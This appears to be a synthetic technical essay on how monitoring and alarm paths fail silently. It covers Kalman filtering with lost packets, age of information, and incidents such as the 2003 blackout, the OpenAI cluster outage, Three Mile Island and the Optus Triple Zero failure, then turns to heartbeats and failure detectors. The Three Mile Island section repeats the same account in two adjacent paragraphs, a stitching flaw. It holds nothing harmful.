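Long gaps are rare, but they make the error much larger. A gap of *n* lost packets has a probability proportional to (1 − *p*)ⁿ and multiplies the squared error by *a*²ⁿ. If half the packets are lost and *a* = 1.5, a gap one packet longer is half as likely but makes the squared error 2.25 times larger. Longer gaps then contribute more to the average than shorter ones, so the average grows without bound. With *a* = 1.2, the squared error grows only 1.44 times per loss, so longer gaps contribute less than shorter ones and the average stays finite.

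For a perfect sensor and *q* = 1, the average squared error is 1/(1 − (1 − *p*)*a*²), which gives these values:

| Share of packets that arrive | Average squared error, *a* = 1.2 | Average squared error, *a* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.17 | 1.29 |
| 70% | 1.76 | 3.08 |
| 60% | 2.36 | 10 |
| 50% | 3.57 | No limit |
| 35% | 15.6 | No limit |
| 31% | 156 | No limit |
| 30% | No limit | No limit |

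The estimate gets much worse well before it reaches the threshold, so a designer should stay far above it.

Sinopoli and colleagues also simulated a system with a growth factor of 1.25 in magnitude, for which the threshold arrival rate is 36%. They write that raising the arrival rate from 30% to 40% reduced the error by a factor of about 1,000. However, their plots are labeled 10% and 15%, both below the threshold. The formula doesn't depend on this simulation, but the discrepancy makes the reported reduction hard to rely on.

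A system with several variables has several growth factors, and the largest replaces *a*. The threshold may then be higher than 1 − 1/*a*², because a single measurement may show only part of the state. For example, one position reading after a long gap doesn't reveal a vehicle's speed. *Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (Mo and Sinopoli, 2010) gives the exact threshold for a much wider class of systems. A sensor with its own processor can avoid the problem by running the filter locally and sending its estimate instead of the raw reading. The first packet to get through then includes the information from all the lost readings.

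If *a* is less than 1, deviations die out without any correction and the threshold is zero. With *a* = 0.9 and *q* = 1, the squared error settles at about 5.3 even if no packet arrives. The error is bounded, but this does not protect against a fault that the model leaves out, such as a valve that sticks open.

### What the average hides

An estimate can be good on most steps even when its average squared error is unbounded. In the example with *a* = 1.2 and 30% of packets arriving, the expected squared error is at most 2.44 on just over half of all steps. On about 1% of steps, it is at least 372, which corresponds to a typical error of 19 °C. An engineer who watched this system for a few minutes might conclude that it worked well.

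*Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations* (2009) shows, for a system with one variable, that the threshold also depends on how one measures the error. By the same reasoning as before, the average absolute error stays bounded if *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*a*. For *a* = 1.2, this threshold is 17%, compared with 31% for the squared error and 52% for the fourth power of the error, which gives more weight to rare large errors. For safety, the chance of a gap long enough to let the reactor overheat is probably more useful than any of these numbers.

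The chance of a long gap between packets depends heavily on whether losses come in bursts, as they often do when something blocks a wireless signal. Suppose a network delivers 95% of packets, but a lost packet is followed by another loss 80% of the time. Each additional lost packet then multiplies the probability of the gap by 0.8 and the squared error by 1.44. The product is 1.15, so the average squared error grows without limit, even though the network loses only 5% of packets. If losses were independent, the average would stay bounded at loss rates up to 69%. The loss rate alone is therefore a poor specification for a network in a control loop.

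*Fast Feedback Control over Multi-hop Wireless Networks with Mode Changes* (2019) describes a hardware test in which a controller balanced a pendulum over a wireless link, with an update every 20 ms. The experimenters made the devices drop 15%, 45% or 75% of messages. Control got worse as losses increased, but the pendulum stayed up even at 75%. This is plausible under the formula, which allows 75% loss if the losses are independent and the error grows by less than about 15% per step. At that rate, the error doubles in roughly a tenth of a second.

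The experimenters also tried bursts of losses, whose effect varied widely with the pendulum's position and the last command before the burst. After a burst, the controller went to its maximum of 10 volts and usually took 1 to 2 seconds to bring the pendulum back from a critical position.

### Sending more often can make the data older

Sending readings more often lets the loop tolerate a higher share of lost packets. If the transmitter sends one every 50 ms, the growth factor per step falls from 1.2 to about 1.1, and the share of packets that must arrive falls from 31% to 17%. But the extra packets use network capacity, and if they have to queue, every reading arrives later.

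Kaul, Yates and Gruteser (2012), in *Real-Time Status*, analysed this trade-off using a measure called the age of information. If *u*(*t*) is the time at which the source generated the newest update that the receiver has, the age at time *t* is

age = *t* − *u*(*t*)

The age of a reading is different from its delay. If a reading took 20 ms to arrive, its delay stays at 20 ms, but its age keeps growing until a newer reading arrives. *Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) recommends age for tight feedback loops because it measures how out of date the receiver's information is.

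Consider a link that can send *m* updates per second on average and sends them in the order in which they come. The load *r* is the rate of new updates divided by *m*. If updates come at random times and the time to send each one is also random (with an exponential distribution), the average age is

average age = (1/*m*)(1 + 1/*r* + *r*²/(1 − *r*))

The first term is the time it takes to send an update, the second comes from the wait for a new one, and the third comes from the queue. For a link with *m* = 10:

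| Load | New updates per second | Average delay | Average age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.11 s | 1.1 s |
| 0.53 | 5.3 | 0.21 s | 0.35 s |
| 0.9 | 9 | 1.0 s | 1.0 s |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 10 s | 10 s |

At a load of 0.1, each update arrives quickly, but the receiver waits about a second for the next one. At 0.9, updates are frequent but spend most of their time in the queue. The age of the receiver's latest update is lowest at a load of about 0.53, when the link is idle almost half the time. An operator who tries to keep the link fully used, which would make sense for file transfers, will get stale readings. Other traffic patterns change the numbers, but if updates come faster than the link can send them, the queue and the age grow without limit.

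Sending the newest update first can help a lot. Luo, Delfani and colleagues (2025), in *From Information Freshness to Semantics of Information and Goal-oriented Communications*, note that this policy can achieve a lower average age than first come, first served. If each new update immediately replaces the one being sent, the third term of the formula disappears, and the average age at a load of 0.9 falls from 1.0 to 0.21 seconds. (This relies on random sending times. If every update took the same time to send, constant interruptions could prevent most of them from ever finishing.)

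Discarding old updates is fine for temperature readings but not for brief events, such as a press of an emergency button. Such events need their own queue, or the sender has to keep repeating them.

### When an old reading is still right

A reading's age is only a rough guide to its error. Luo and colleagues explain that expected error increases with age in linear systems with Gaussian noise. In general, though, age does not reflect how the source behaves or what the information is for. A two-second-old reading taken during a runaway reaction may be far less accurate than a ten-minute-old reading from a steady reactor.

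Researchers have therefore proposed other measures. The age of incorrect information is how long the receiver's estimate has been wrong, so it stays at zero while an old value is still true. *How Far Back in Time a Digital Twin Reflects the State* (2026) proposes the age of staleness, which is how long ago the receiver's current estimate was last true.

Suppose the reactor stopped heating at 10:00, held its temperature until 10:20, and then began to cool, while the screen showed "heating" throughout. At 10:21, a delayed message changes the screen to "holding". This is still wrong, so the age of incorrect information is 21 minutes and keeps growing. But the age of staleness drops from 21 minutes to 1, because the screen is now only one minute behind.

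Both measures count every wrong value equally, but a missed alarm is usually much worse than a false one. Luo and colleagues describe separate measures for missed and false alarms, which let a designer give more network capacity to messages that could correct a missed alarm.

These newer measures are mostly useful for designing and testing a channel. A receiver in operation can't compute them, because it would need to know the reactor's true state. It can compute the ordinary age from a time stamp, as long as the clocks at the two ends agree. Showing the age is a simple way to expose a dead channel, since a frozen reading would appear as "300 °C, 14 minutes ago".

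### Holding the last value or predicting the next

When a reading goes missing, the controller can either hold the last value or predict the current one from a model. Suppose the reactor is 10 °C above its target, the valve doesn't move, and three readings in a row are lost. If the deviation grows by a factor of 1.2 between readings, it reaches 17.3 °C. A controller that holds the last value still uses 10 °C. A prediction with the correct growth factor gives 17.3 °C, and one with a growth factor of 1.1 gives 13.3 °C, so even a fairly poor model is more accurate than holding here. For a temperature that hardly changes, holding works just as well and needs no model.

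Prediction is less reliable when commands can be lost too. Suppose the controller sends a command that should remove the whole 10 °C deviation, and neither the command nor the next reading gets through. The model predicts a deviation of zero, but the actual deviation has grown to 12 °C. If the operator's screen shows the prediction, the situation will look better than before the failure. The valve therefore needs to confirm the commands it receives, and the screen should mark predicted values as predictions.

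A Kalman filter provides some protection because it also calculates how uncertain its prediction is. With *a* = 1.2, *q* = 1 and a perfect sensor, the expected squared error is 1.0 when every packet arrives and rises to 2.4, 4.5, 7.5 and 11.8 over four successive losses. An engineer who can tolerate a typical error of 3 °C, or a squared error of 9, could have the system stop after the fourth loss. The calculation depends on the model, however, so a wrong growth factor makes the calculated uncertainty wrong as well.

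A similar choice arises when a command to the valve goes missing. The valve can repeat the last command or apply no correction. *To zero or to hold control inputs with lossy links?* (Schenato, 2009) compares the two and finds that neither is always better, even for systems with one variable. If the reactor needs a steady supply of steam to stay at its target, repeating the last command is sensible, because shutting the valve would cool the reactor. If the last command was a large one-time correction, repeating it overshoots. In the example, repeating a correction that removed a 10 °C deviation would push the reactor 12 °C below its target.

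*Optimal Control of Systems with Multichannel Packet Loss* (Casbolt, Jones and Esnaola, 2019) cites an earlier comparison in which applying no correction performed better when losses were frequent or when large corrections carried little penalty. That fits the example, since large corrections do the most harm when repeated.

A controller can also send a short plan with each command, such as the valve positions for the next five steps. If the next packet is lost, the valve follows the plan. Hespanha and colleagues describe such controllers and note that covering lost packets requires predicting further ahead. If the plan runs out before a new packet arrives, the valve needs a default action.

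### Sending only when something has changed

A sensor can reduce traffic by computing the same prediction as the controller and sending a reading only when it differs from that prediction by more than a set amount. Luo and colleagues cite a proof that, for a simple random source where each message is penalized, this kind of threshold rule combined with a Kalman-like filter is the best possible design.

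The drawback is that silence can again mean either an accurate prediction or a dead channel. Some designs that Hespanha and colleagues describe assume that the sensor immediately learns whether each packet arrived, but this doesn't help a controller whose sensor has lost power. A sensor that reports only changes therefore also needs a heartbeat.

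## How alarm and status paths fail unnoticed

It helps to sort silent failures by what the receiver sees, because this determines what kind of check could expose them.

| What the receiver sees | Example with the reactor | A check that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The alarm program has stalled, so the alarm list stays empty | A test alarm or a heartbeat |
| An old value shown as current | The screen still shows 300 °C from before the link died | The age of the reading |
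| A false value | A light shows "valve closed" because someone ordered the valve to close | A second measurement of a different kind |
| A true value for only part of the system | The sensor is accurate, but the hot spot is at the other end of the vessel | A measurement where the harm would occur |
| Silence from a muted alarm | Someone turned off the horn during maintenance and forgot about it | A test that ends with the person who must respond |

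One fault can cause several of these failures at once. On the afternoon of the 2003 blackout, operators in Ohio had an empty alarm list and charts that kept plotting old values.

### The stalled alarm program

The blackout of 14 August 2003 cut power to about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario, some of them for four days. Estimates of its cost in the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion. The most detailed account is the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

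The trouble began at FirstEnergy, a utility that supplied Cleveland and Akron. One of its main lines ran into the territory of a neighbouring utility, American Electric Power (AEP). Both utilities had reliability coordinators, which watch the grid across several utilities. FirstEnergy's was the Midwest ISO (MISO), and AEP's was PJM.

FirstEnergy's control room relied on an energy management system to collect measurements from power plants and substations and to raise an alarm when a line disconnected or a value passed its limit. The last valid alarm came in at 14:14. Soon afterwards, the alarm program got stuck on a single event, and new data piled up behind it until they overflowed their buffer.

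Most of the other programs kept collecting correct measurements of FirstEnergy's grid and sending them to MISO and AEP. FirstEnergy's operators could have found the same data by going through many screens, but they had no reason to try. Engineers can set up an energy management system to raise an alarm when its alarm program fails, but FirstEnergy's system didn't have this function.

It took about eight weeks to find the bug. According to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug*, the software's maker, GE Energy, could reproduce the failure only by adding delays to the program. Two processes had gained write access to the same data during a window of a few milliseconds, which corrupted the data and sent the alarm program into an endless loop. Programmers call this kind of bug a race condition because the outcome depends on the timing of the processes.

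A GE Energy manager told The Register that the software had run for more than three million hours without triggering the bug. At one failure per three million hours, a single utility would hit the bug about once in 340 years. But more than 100 utilities used the software, so one of them would hit it every three or four years.

### A backup that inherited the fault

At 14:41, the server running the alarm program failed because the program had stalled, because data for remote terminals had backed up, or both. The system then moved the server's programs to a backup, as designed. But the alarm program was still stalled when it was moved, and the backup failed 13 minutes later.

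This kind of backup protects against a broken disk or power supply, but not against corrupted data in a program's memory if the backup receives a copy of that data. The two servers therefore had a common-cause failure, which is left out of any calculation that treats their failures as independent.

With both servers down, the operators' screens also slowed. A new display normally took 1 to 3 seconds to appear but could now take 59. The control room also had paper charts that plotted the load on important lines. The paper kept scrolling, but the pens drew only a flat line at the last valid value. The investigators found no sign that any operator noticed.

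Each server failure sent an automatic page to FirstEnergy's computer support staff, but they didn't tell the operators. By 15:08 they had restarted the first server. Its diagnostics showed that every expected process was running, so they concluded that they had fixed the problem.

The alarm program was running but still frozen. The diagnostics had checked only that it was running, not that it was processing alarms. The support staff didn't call the control room to ask whether alarms were arriving, which would have been a better test. Clearing the fault required a full shutdown and restart of the system, which FirstEnergy carried out early the next morning.

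### The regional coordinator's state estimator

MISO might have noticed what FirstEnergy missed. MISO's main tool was a state estimator, a program that fits a mathematical model of the grid to incoming measurements and calculates the voltages and power flows. A second program, for contingency analysis, tests whether the grid could withstand the loss of another line or power plant. Both programs need data on which lines are in service.

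At about 12:15, the state estimator's results disagreed badly with the measurements because the model still included a line that had gone out of service. An analyst turned off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes, corrected the model, and got good results from both programs by 13:07. He then went to lunch without turning the trigger back on, and nobody noticed until about 14:40.

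When the staff restarted the estimator, it failed again. The Stuart–Atlanta line, outside MISO's area, had hit a tree at 14:02, and MISO's model did not receive the line's status automatically. An engineer suspected this line, but at 15:09 an operator mistakenly told him it was in service. About 20 minutes later, the operator phoned PJM to check. The two programs produced good results by 15:41 and returned to normal automatic operation at 16:04, two minutes before the failures began to spread beyond Ohio.

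The failure of MISO's estimator went unnoticed for only about an hour and a half, from 13:07 to 14:40. After that, the staff knew the estimator was not working but didn't know why.

MISO also received a signal whenever one of FirstEnergy's circuit breakers opened. These signals appeared as changes in breaker status, and an operator had to look up which line each breaker belonged to. MISO's operators missed the signals and did not learn about the first major line failure until that evening, when they went through the breaker log. Another MISO tool, which monitored selected groups of lines, operated as if the failed line were still carrying power.

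### Ninety minutes of phone calls

While the alarms were dead, three of FirstEnergy's large 345-kilovolt lines touched trees and disconnected. People outside the control room began to call.

| Time of event | What happened on the grid | What FirstEnergy's operators heard |
|---|---|---|
| 14:27 | Star–South Canton disconnects and reconnects | At 14:32, AEP asks about it. FirstEnergy has seen nothing |
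| 15:05 | Harding–Chamberlin fails at 44% of its rated load | At 15:19, AEP confirms the 14:27 event. The operator has no alarm and sees no problem |
| 15:32 | Hanna–Juniper fails at 88% | At about 15:35, two power plants and another FirstEnergy control centre report disturbances. MISO calls about an overload at 15:36 |
| 15:41 | Star–South Canton fails at 93% of its emergency rating | At 15:42, an operator tells the support staff that nothing seems to be updating |
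| 16:06 | Sammis–Star fails, and the blackout spreads | |

The operators used the empty alarm list as evidence against the callers. This was more reasonable for the first call than for the later ones. Suppose that 5% of callers who report a problem are mistaken, that the alarm system is dead 1% of the time, and that a working system would always show a real problem. After one call about a problem that isn't on the list, the chance that the alarms are dead is

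0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 17%

A single caller is probably wrong, but a second, independent caller raises the chance that they are right to 80%, and a third raises it to 99%. The operators should have started from a probability higher than 1%, since FirstEnergy staff told investigators that the alarms had failed before, and one said that this was not unusual.

The calculation works only if one person has heard about all the calls. At FirstEnergy, different operators took the calls and rarely told each other about them. Each operator kept a separate handwritten log, and the operator responsible for voltage sat across the hall from the others. The control room also had no map board, a wall display of all the major lines that might have shown the failures together.

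A warning about a real fault could also look wrong. At 15:45, a tree-trimming crew reported seeing a line hit a tree, but it named the Eastlake–Juniper line, where the operator could see power flowing. The crew had seen the fault on Hanna–Juniper, which runs nearby.

The first evidence that anyone in the control room understood the computer problem is from 15:42, 88 minutes after the last alarm, when an operator told the support staff, "I think we've got something seriously sick." (In another passage of the report, the support staff tell the operators, but the more detailed accounts match the version given here.) The operators then discussed a full restart but decided against it because the grid was already precarious and a restart would have temporarily left them with even less information.

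Even after the operators recognised that the alarms had failed, they did not immediately understand what had happened to the grid. At around 15:45, the shift supervisor told his manager that it looked as if they were losing the system. But when PJM called at 15:56 about an overloaded line, FirstEnergy still thought the main problem was at AEP, and it never declared an emergency.

### What the dead alarms caused

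The three lines failed because they touched trees that FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall, not because of the alarm failure. All three were carrying loads within their emergency ratings at the time. The alarm failure was also unrelated to the 13:31 shutdown of Eastlake 5, a large power plant near Cleveland, and to FirstEnergy's inadequate studies of how low its voltages could safely go.

The operators' inaction was also partly due to FirstEnergy not routinely running contingency analyses. It did not run one after it lost Eastlake 5, although its alarms were still working. With a working alarm at 15:05, the operators would have learned that they had lost a line, but perhaps not that losing one more would overload others.

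The operators lost time because their alarms had failed. They could have known about the first lost line an hour before the blackout spread, and industry rules gave them 30 minutes to make the grid secure again. The only effective remedy would have been deliberately disconnecting customers. In the task force's simulations, cutting 1,500 MW around Cleveland and Akron, about an eighth of FirstEnergy's load, before the Sammis–Star line failed would have prevented the wider blackout. But according to the report, it may already have been too late by 15:46, so it is unclear how long the operators had.

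It's also unclear whether they would have acted. FirstEnergy had no automatic system for cutting load in such a situation and could disconnect few customers remotely. Its operators had not trained for emergencies on a simulator. AEP and PJM had better information, but at 15:35 they started arranging a 350 MW cut in power transfers that would have done little to relieve the overload.

In its final report on the 2003 blackout, the task force named four groups of causes. The silent alarm failure belongs to one of them, FirstEnergy's poor awareness of its own system. Most items in that group concern missing procedures and tools, including the lack of any procedure to keep operators informed about whether their monitoring tools worked. The Register slightly overstated the alarm failure's role when it reported that the final report listed it as a direct cause. In *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004),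 NERC, the industry's own reliability council, explicitly rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and looks for causes in the decisions of people and organisations.

Fixing this bug, as GE Energy could do, seems right for prevention. But another bug could stall the next alarm program, and the operators would again need a way to find out that it had stalled.

### Cached addresses at OpenAI

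An old value can also keep a system working while hiding a fault. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* describes an outage on 11 December 2024 that began with an attempt to improve monitoring.

OpenAI runs its services on large groups of machines called clusters, which it manages with Kubernetes software. Each cluster has a data plane, which does the work for users, and a control plane, which administers the machines. That afternoon, engineers rolled out a new telemetry service to collect detailed measurements from the control planes. The service caused every machine to send requests to the control plane, and each request took more work to answer in a larger cluster.

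If the work per request grows in proportion to the number of machines, the total load grows with its square:

total load = number of machines × work per request ∝ (number of machines)²

If load grows with the square of cluster size, a cluster of 5,000 machines would have 2,500 times the load of a test cluster of 100 (both sizes are illustrative). OpenAI's test cluster showed no problem, but the control planes of most of its large clusters failed.

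Users didn't notice at first. The programs in a cluster find each other through DNS, a directory that translates names into network addresses. This directory depended on the control plane, but each machine kept a cache of recent answers. Most of the stale addresses in the cache still worked, so the services kept running until the entries expired over the next 20 minutes. During the rollout, the engineers monitored the health of these services but didn't sufficiently monitor the clusters they ran on. The rollout continued until 3:20 pm and reached every cluster.

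A cache like this is useful when the directory is down for a few seconds, because users never notice the interruption. In a longer failure, it delays discovery of the problem. Measuring how many answers came from the cache, and how old they were, would have distinguished a short interruption from a longer failure.

OpenAI's alarms worked, unlike FirstEnergy's. Alerts fired at 3:13 pm, three minutes before customers were affected, and engineers identified the cause by 3:16. But they could not remove the telemetry service without the control planes it had overloaded. They had to reduce the load by other means first, and the last cluster recovered at 7:38 pm. Faster detection would have done little to shorten the four-hour outage, although an earlier sign of trouble might have stopped the rollout before it reached every cluster. OpenAI promised to provide emergency access to the control planes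 and to roll out changes in stages, with checks on both the services and the clusters.

### The valve light at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to release excess pressure and then stuck open. When the control system ordered it to close, a light in the control room went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed.

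In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open, but its indicator light in the control room went out because the light was wired to show only whether the valve's electrical actuator had power. Reactor coolant escaped for more than two hours before someone closed a second valve in the same pipe. The operators had also reduced the flow of emergency cooling water because a misleading reading from another instrument led them to think there was plenty of coolant, and part of the reactor core melted.

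The light's circuit worked, and a voltmeter or a checksum would have confirmed that the signal was correct. The mistake was in the label, which presented the order sent to the valve as the valve's position. The two agree only as long as the valve works, which is what an operator needs to find out in an emergency. A controller makes the same mistake when it assumes a command has arrived and displays its prediction as a measurement.

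A switch on the valve stem would have measured the valve's position more directly. A flow meter in the discharge pipe would have come closer to showing whether coolant was escaping, which was what mattered. The plant did have a temperature sensor on that pipe, and its readings were high, but the operators knew the valve had leaked before the accident and could attribute the heat to that leak.

### Failed emergency calls at Optus

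Shortly after midnight on 18 September 2025, the Australian telecommunications company Optus upgraded a firewall. For about 14 hours, many calls to Triple Zero, the country's emergency number, failed in several states and territories. Chisholm, speaking for the federal communications department in *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*, linked the failure to three deaths.

Optus commissioned an independent review by Kerry Schott, an executive with infrastructure experience. According to The Edge Singapore, Schott found that Optus lacked the automated safeguards that should have detected failing emergency calls within minutes. Senior teams did not notice the outage for more than 13 hours, although customers had reported it to the company's call centres early in the day.

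Other measurements probably looked normal. RNZ reported that the upgrade shut down equipment without redirecting calls, but that ordinary calls found another route and emergency calls did not. If an alarm watched only the total number of completed calls, it would have had little to react to. Information Age gives the number of Triple Zero calls through the affected part of the network as just over 600, of which about 75% failed. That is around 32 failed calls per hour, which is very few for a national telephone company. (Chisholm's figure is higher, with more than 600 calls unable to connect.)

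A separate alarm for emergency calls could have been fast even at this low volume. It could, for example, have fired when at least five of the last ten calls had failed. If 1% of emergency calls normally fail, about one group of ten in 40 million would set off this alarm by chance. With 75% of calls failing, 98% of groups would set it off. Ten emergency calls took about 14 minutes to arrive on average, and somewhat longer at night.

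The review attributes the outage itself to human error. Lynch's *Schott review details chain of failures behind Optus September outage* reports at least ten mistakes by Optus and its contractor Nokia, beginning with the planning in August. For example, Nokia's engineers chose a procedure that left out rerouting traffic. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025) contrasts the review's attribution to human error with the software industry's custom, at least in principle, of reviewing incidents without blaming individuals.

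The mistakes made before the upgrade explain why the calls failed, but the missing alarm and the ignored customer reports better explain why they kept failing until the afternoon. As at FirstEnergy, people outside the company's monitoring systems had the right information and told the company.

The status reports to the government were also wrong. Optus notified the department at 2:45 pm and told it seven minutes later that the problem was over and had involved up to 10 calls. The failure was actually dozens of times larger.

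### Gray failure

Engineers who run large computer systems call such situations gray failures. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) describes faults in Microsoft's cloud that degrade a system without stopping it. Its examples, quoted in The Morning Paper's *Gray failure* (2017), include random packet loss, unreliable disk access and severe slowdowns. A machine that stops completely is easier to deal with because other machines can detect the failure and take over its work.

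The defining feature is what Huang and colleagues call differential observability, which means that different parts of a system reach different conclusions about its health. Sarthak gives the condition as follows: at least one application finds the system unhealthy while the observer, such as a health-check program, finds it healthy. The four combinations are:

| | Health check passes | Health check fails |
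|---|---|---|
| **Users are fine** | Normal operation | False alarm, or a fault that users don't notice yet |
| **Users have problems** | Gray failure | Detected failure |

A health check can pass on a faulty network partly because it uses far fewer packets than a user's request. Suppose a faulty switch loses 1% of packets at random. A one-packet health check passes 99% of the time, but a 200-packet request gets through without a loss only 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%, of the time. The network would usually resend the missing packets, so the user would get a slow response instead of none, but the health check would rarely detect the problem.

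Systems also tend to ignore a single failed check, since replacing a healthy machine is expensive. If the observer checks every 10 seconds and reacts only to three failures in a row, 1% packet loss will trigger it only about once every four months. A more sensitive observer would detect this loss sooner, but it would also react more often to harmless disturbances.

A test can also miss a failure because of where it runs. The Paper Trail's *Gray Failures* (2020) gives the example of a service that works perfectly when tested from inside its data centre, while users outside have been stuck behind an overloaded firewall for an hour. More internal tests would not reveal this. The test has to send the same kinds of requests as users do, over the same route.

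FirstEnergy's restarted server fits the definition well. Its diagnostics showed every process running, while the operators who depended on it received no alarms. Optus also fits if its monitoring covered only the network as a whole.

Huang and colleagues argue that gray failures tend to cause the major breakdowns of cloud systems, and that designers should therefore try to close the gap between what different components can observe. For example, designers could compare error reports from applications with the health checks. The evidence that gray failures cause major breakdowns comes from experience at one company, so the share they cause at other companies may differ. Seven years later, Li and Huang (2024) made the same argument in *Gray Failure*, a conference talk with further cases from Microsoft's cloud, so the problem had evidently persisted.

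A user who reports a problem may have a broken computer or may have made a mistake, and a monitoring team that investigated every complaint would have time for little else. But several complaints from unrelated users are strong evidence of a real problem, and FirstEnergy should have treated the several phone calls it received the same way.

### Diabetes alerts on a silenced phone

The remaining kind of failure happens at the end of the path. Many people with diabetes wear a sensor that continuously measures their glucose and sends the readings to a phone app. If their glucose gets dangerously low, the app sounds an alert, which may have to wake them.

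In February 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2025) warned that some users had not received or not heard glucose alerts on their smartphones. This can happen even when the sensor, the radio link and the app all work correctly. ACP's *FDA warns about smartphone systems, glucose tests* (2025) lists some of the settings responsible, including notification permissions and the "do not disturb" and "focus" modes. Someone who turns on one of these modes to avoid messages from colleagues may also silence a glucose alert.

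Users can also silence alerts without changing any alert settings. The FDA warned that connecting wireless earphones or a car's audio system can change the volume of alerts or prevent their delivery. Updating the phone's operating system can have a similar effect if the app doesn't support the new version. Alerts that worked when the user tested them may therefore fail later.

The FDA advised users to turn off automatic system updates until they confirm that the app is compatible, and to check their alert settings each time they install an update or add an accessory. According to the American Hospital Association (AHA, 2025), the FDA was also working with manufacturers to ensure that users' alert settings are evaluated before they start using a device.

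Checking the settings is useful, but a test alert that the user has to hear is a stronger check. An app could also ask the user to acknowledge each urgent alert, and call a relative if the user doesn't respond. A missing response would then signal a problem, whichever setting caused it. The same applies to other alerts sent to someone's phone, including those from monitors at AI companies.

The reports to the FDA came from users who believed they had set up their alerts correctly. Some of the reported failures may have contributed to serious harm, including deaths. The reports can't show how common the problem is, because a user who sleeps through an alert and wakes up unharmed may never find out there was one.

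## Heartbeats and timeouts

A receiver can detect a missing message only if messages are due at known times. FirstEnergy's alarm program sent messages only when something happened on the grid, so its silence could mean either that nothing had happened or that the program had failed. If it had also sent a heartbeat to a separate monitor every 10 seconds, and the heartbeats had stopped along with the alarms, the monitor could have alerted the operators within a minute.

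A heartbeat monitor raises an alarm when an expected message fails to arrive on time. Engineers often call this a dead man's switch, after the handle that a train driver must hold down to keep the train moving. The watchdog timer in a safety controller works the same way.

The sender can push heartbeats on a fixed schedule, or the monitor can poll the sender and wait for a reply, as newer fire panels do with their detectors. A pushed heartbeat takes one message and tests only the direction in which alarms travel. A poll takes two messages, and the network can lose either, but the monitor controls when the check happens and can measure the round-trip time. *A literature review of failure detection* also lists a push-pull model. In a typical version, the monitor waits for heartbeats and polls only when one is late.

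### Dead or slow

Suppose the monitor's timeout is 25 seconds. A program that has crashed and a program whose next heartbeat is stuck in the network for 26 seconds produce the same silence until the timeout expires. A longer timeout doesn't solve this, because a message can be delayed longer than any timeout. Silence proves a crash only if the network never loses a message and has a known maximum delay, and few shared networks can guarantee either.

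The best-known theoretical result in this area concerns machines that have to agree despite this ambiguity. Suppose three controllers must decide together whether to open the reactor's relief valve. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved that no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision if even one controller might crash. They assume that messages can take any length of time and controllers can run at any speed, but that every message eventually arrives exactly once. The controllers also have no synchronised clocks, so they can't use timeouts.

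The first step of the proof shows that some set of starting votes doesn't settle the outcome. One set of votes leads to "open" and another to "shut", and changing one vote at a time turns the first set into the second. At some point, changing a single controller's vote changes the result. But if that controller crashes before it sends anything, the others can't see its vote and must reach the same result either way, so the votes just before or just after that change don't settle the outcome on their own. The second step shows that whenever the outcome is unsettled, the network can deliver the next message at a moment that leaves it unsettled. Repeating this forever delivers every message without producing a decision.

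This endless run can occur without any controller crashing. It is possible because any one controller could crash, so the protocol must be able to decide without it.

The theorem assumes that nobody can tell a dead machine from a slow one and derives its result from that assumption, though people often cite it as proof of the assumption itself. Fischer and colleagues write that their result doesn't make consensus problems unsolvable in practice, but that a solution needs realistic assumptions about timing or a weaker goal, such as reaching a decision with probability 1.

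### Detectors that are allowed to be wrong

In *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, Chandra and Toueg (1996) asked how useful a failure detector can still be if it sometimes makes mistakes. In their model, each controller has a detector that lists the other controllers it suspects have crashed. The detector can remove a controller from the list if the suspicion turns out to be wrong.

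They describe such a detector by its completeness and its accuracy. Completeness means that every controller that crashes eventually ends up on the list for good. Accuracy limits how often working controllers appear there. Each is easy to achieve without the other, since a detector that suspects everyone is complete and one that suspects no one is accurate. Accuracy comes in four grades:

| Accuracy | What the detector guarantees |
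|---|---|
| Strong | It never suspects a controller that hasn't crashed |
| Weak | There is at least one working controller that it never suspects |
| Eventually strong | After some point in time, it suspects no working controller |
| Eventually weak | After some point in time, there is at least one working controller that it no longer suspects |

Completeness has two grades, depending on whether all working controllers come to suspect the crashed one or only some do. The difference hardly matters, because the controllers can send each other their lists of suspects. Each controller adds the names it receives to its own list and removes the sender's name, since a crashed controller couldn't have sent the list.

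Even the last row of the table is enough for the three controllers to agree about the valve, provided that two of them keep working. The method for weak accuracy is the easiest to follow. Each controller waits for a message from each of the others but stops waiting for any that its detector suspects, so a dead controller can't hold up the decision. There is one working controller that nobody ever suspects, so everyone waits for its messages, which give them a common basis for the decision.

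If the detector is worse than assumed, the controllers may never decide, but they will not make conflicting decisions. For many systems this is the right way to fail. In an overheating reactor, however, waiting indefinitely may be unsafe, so the system also needs a default action if the controllers don't decide.

In practice, most detectors use timeouts. Chandra and Toueg suggest that a monitor should lengthen its timeout for a sender each time it finds it wrongly suspected that sender. On many real networks, the false alarms then stop, at least for long enough to get some work done. Harvard's lecture notes *Failure detectors* also describe the weaker grades of detector as more realistic, because networks behave unpredictably.

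Isis, an early toolkit for building such systems, dealt more bluntly with wrongly suspected processes by forcing them to crash, which made the suspicion true.

### Three measures of a detector

A word like "eventually" is of little use to someone who has to choose a timeout, since a detector that notices a crash after an hour is still complete. Chen, Toueg and Aguilera (2000), in *On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors*, proposed three measures that put numbers on speed and accuracy:

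- **Detection time** runs from the crash until the monitor begins to suspect the sender for good.
- **Time between mistakes** runs from the start of one false alarm to the start of the next.
- **Length of a mistake** runs from the start of a false alarm until the monitor trusts the sender again.

The share of time during which the monitor is right about a working sender follows from the last two:

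share of time right = 1 − average length of a mistake / average time between mistakes

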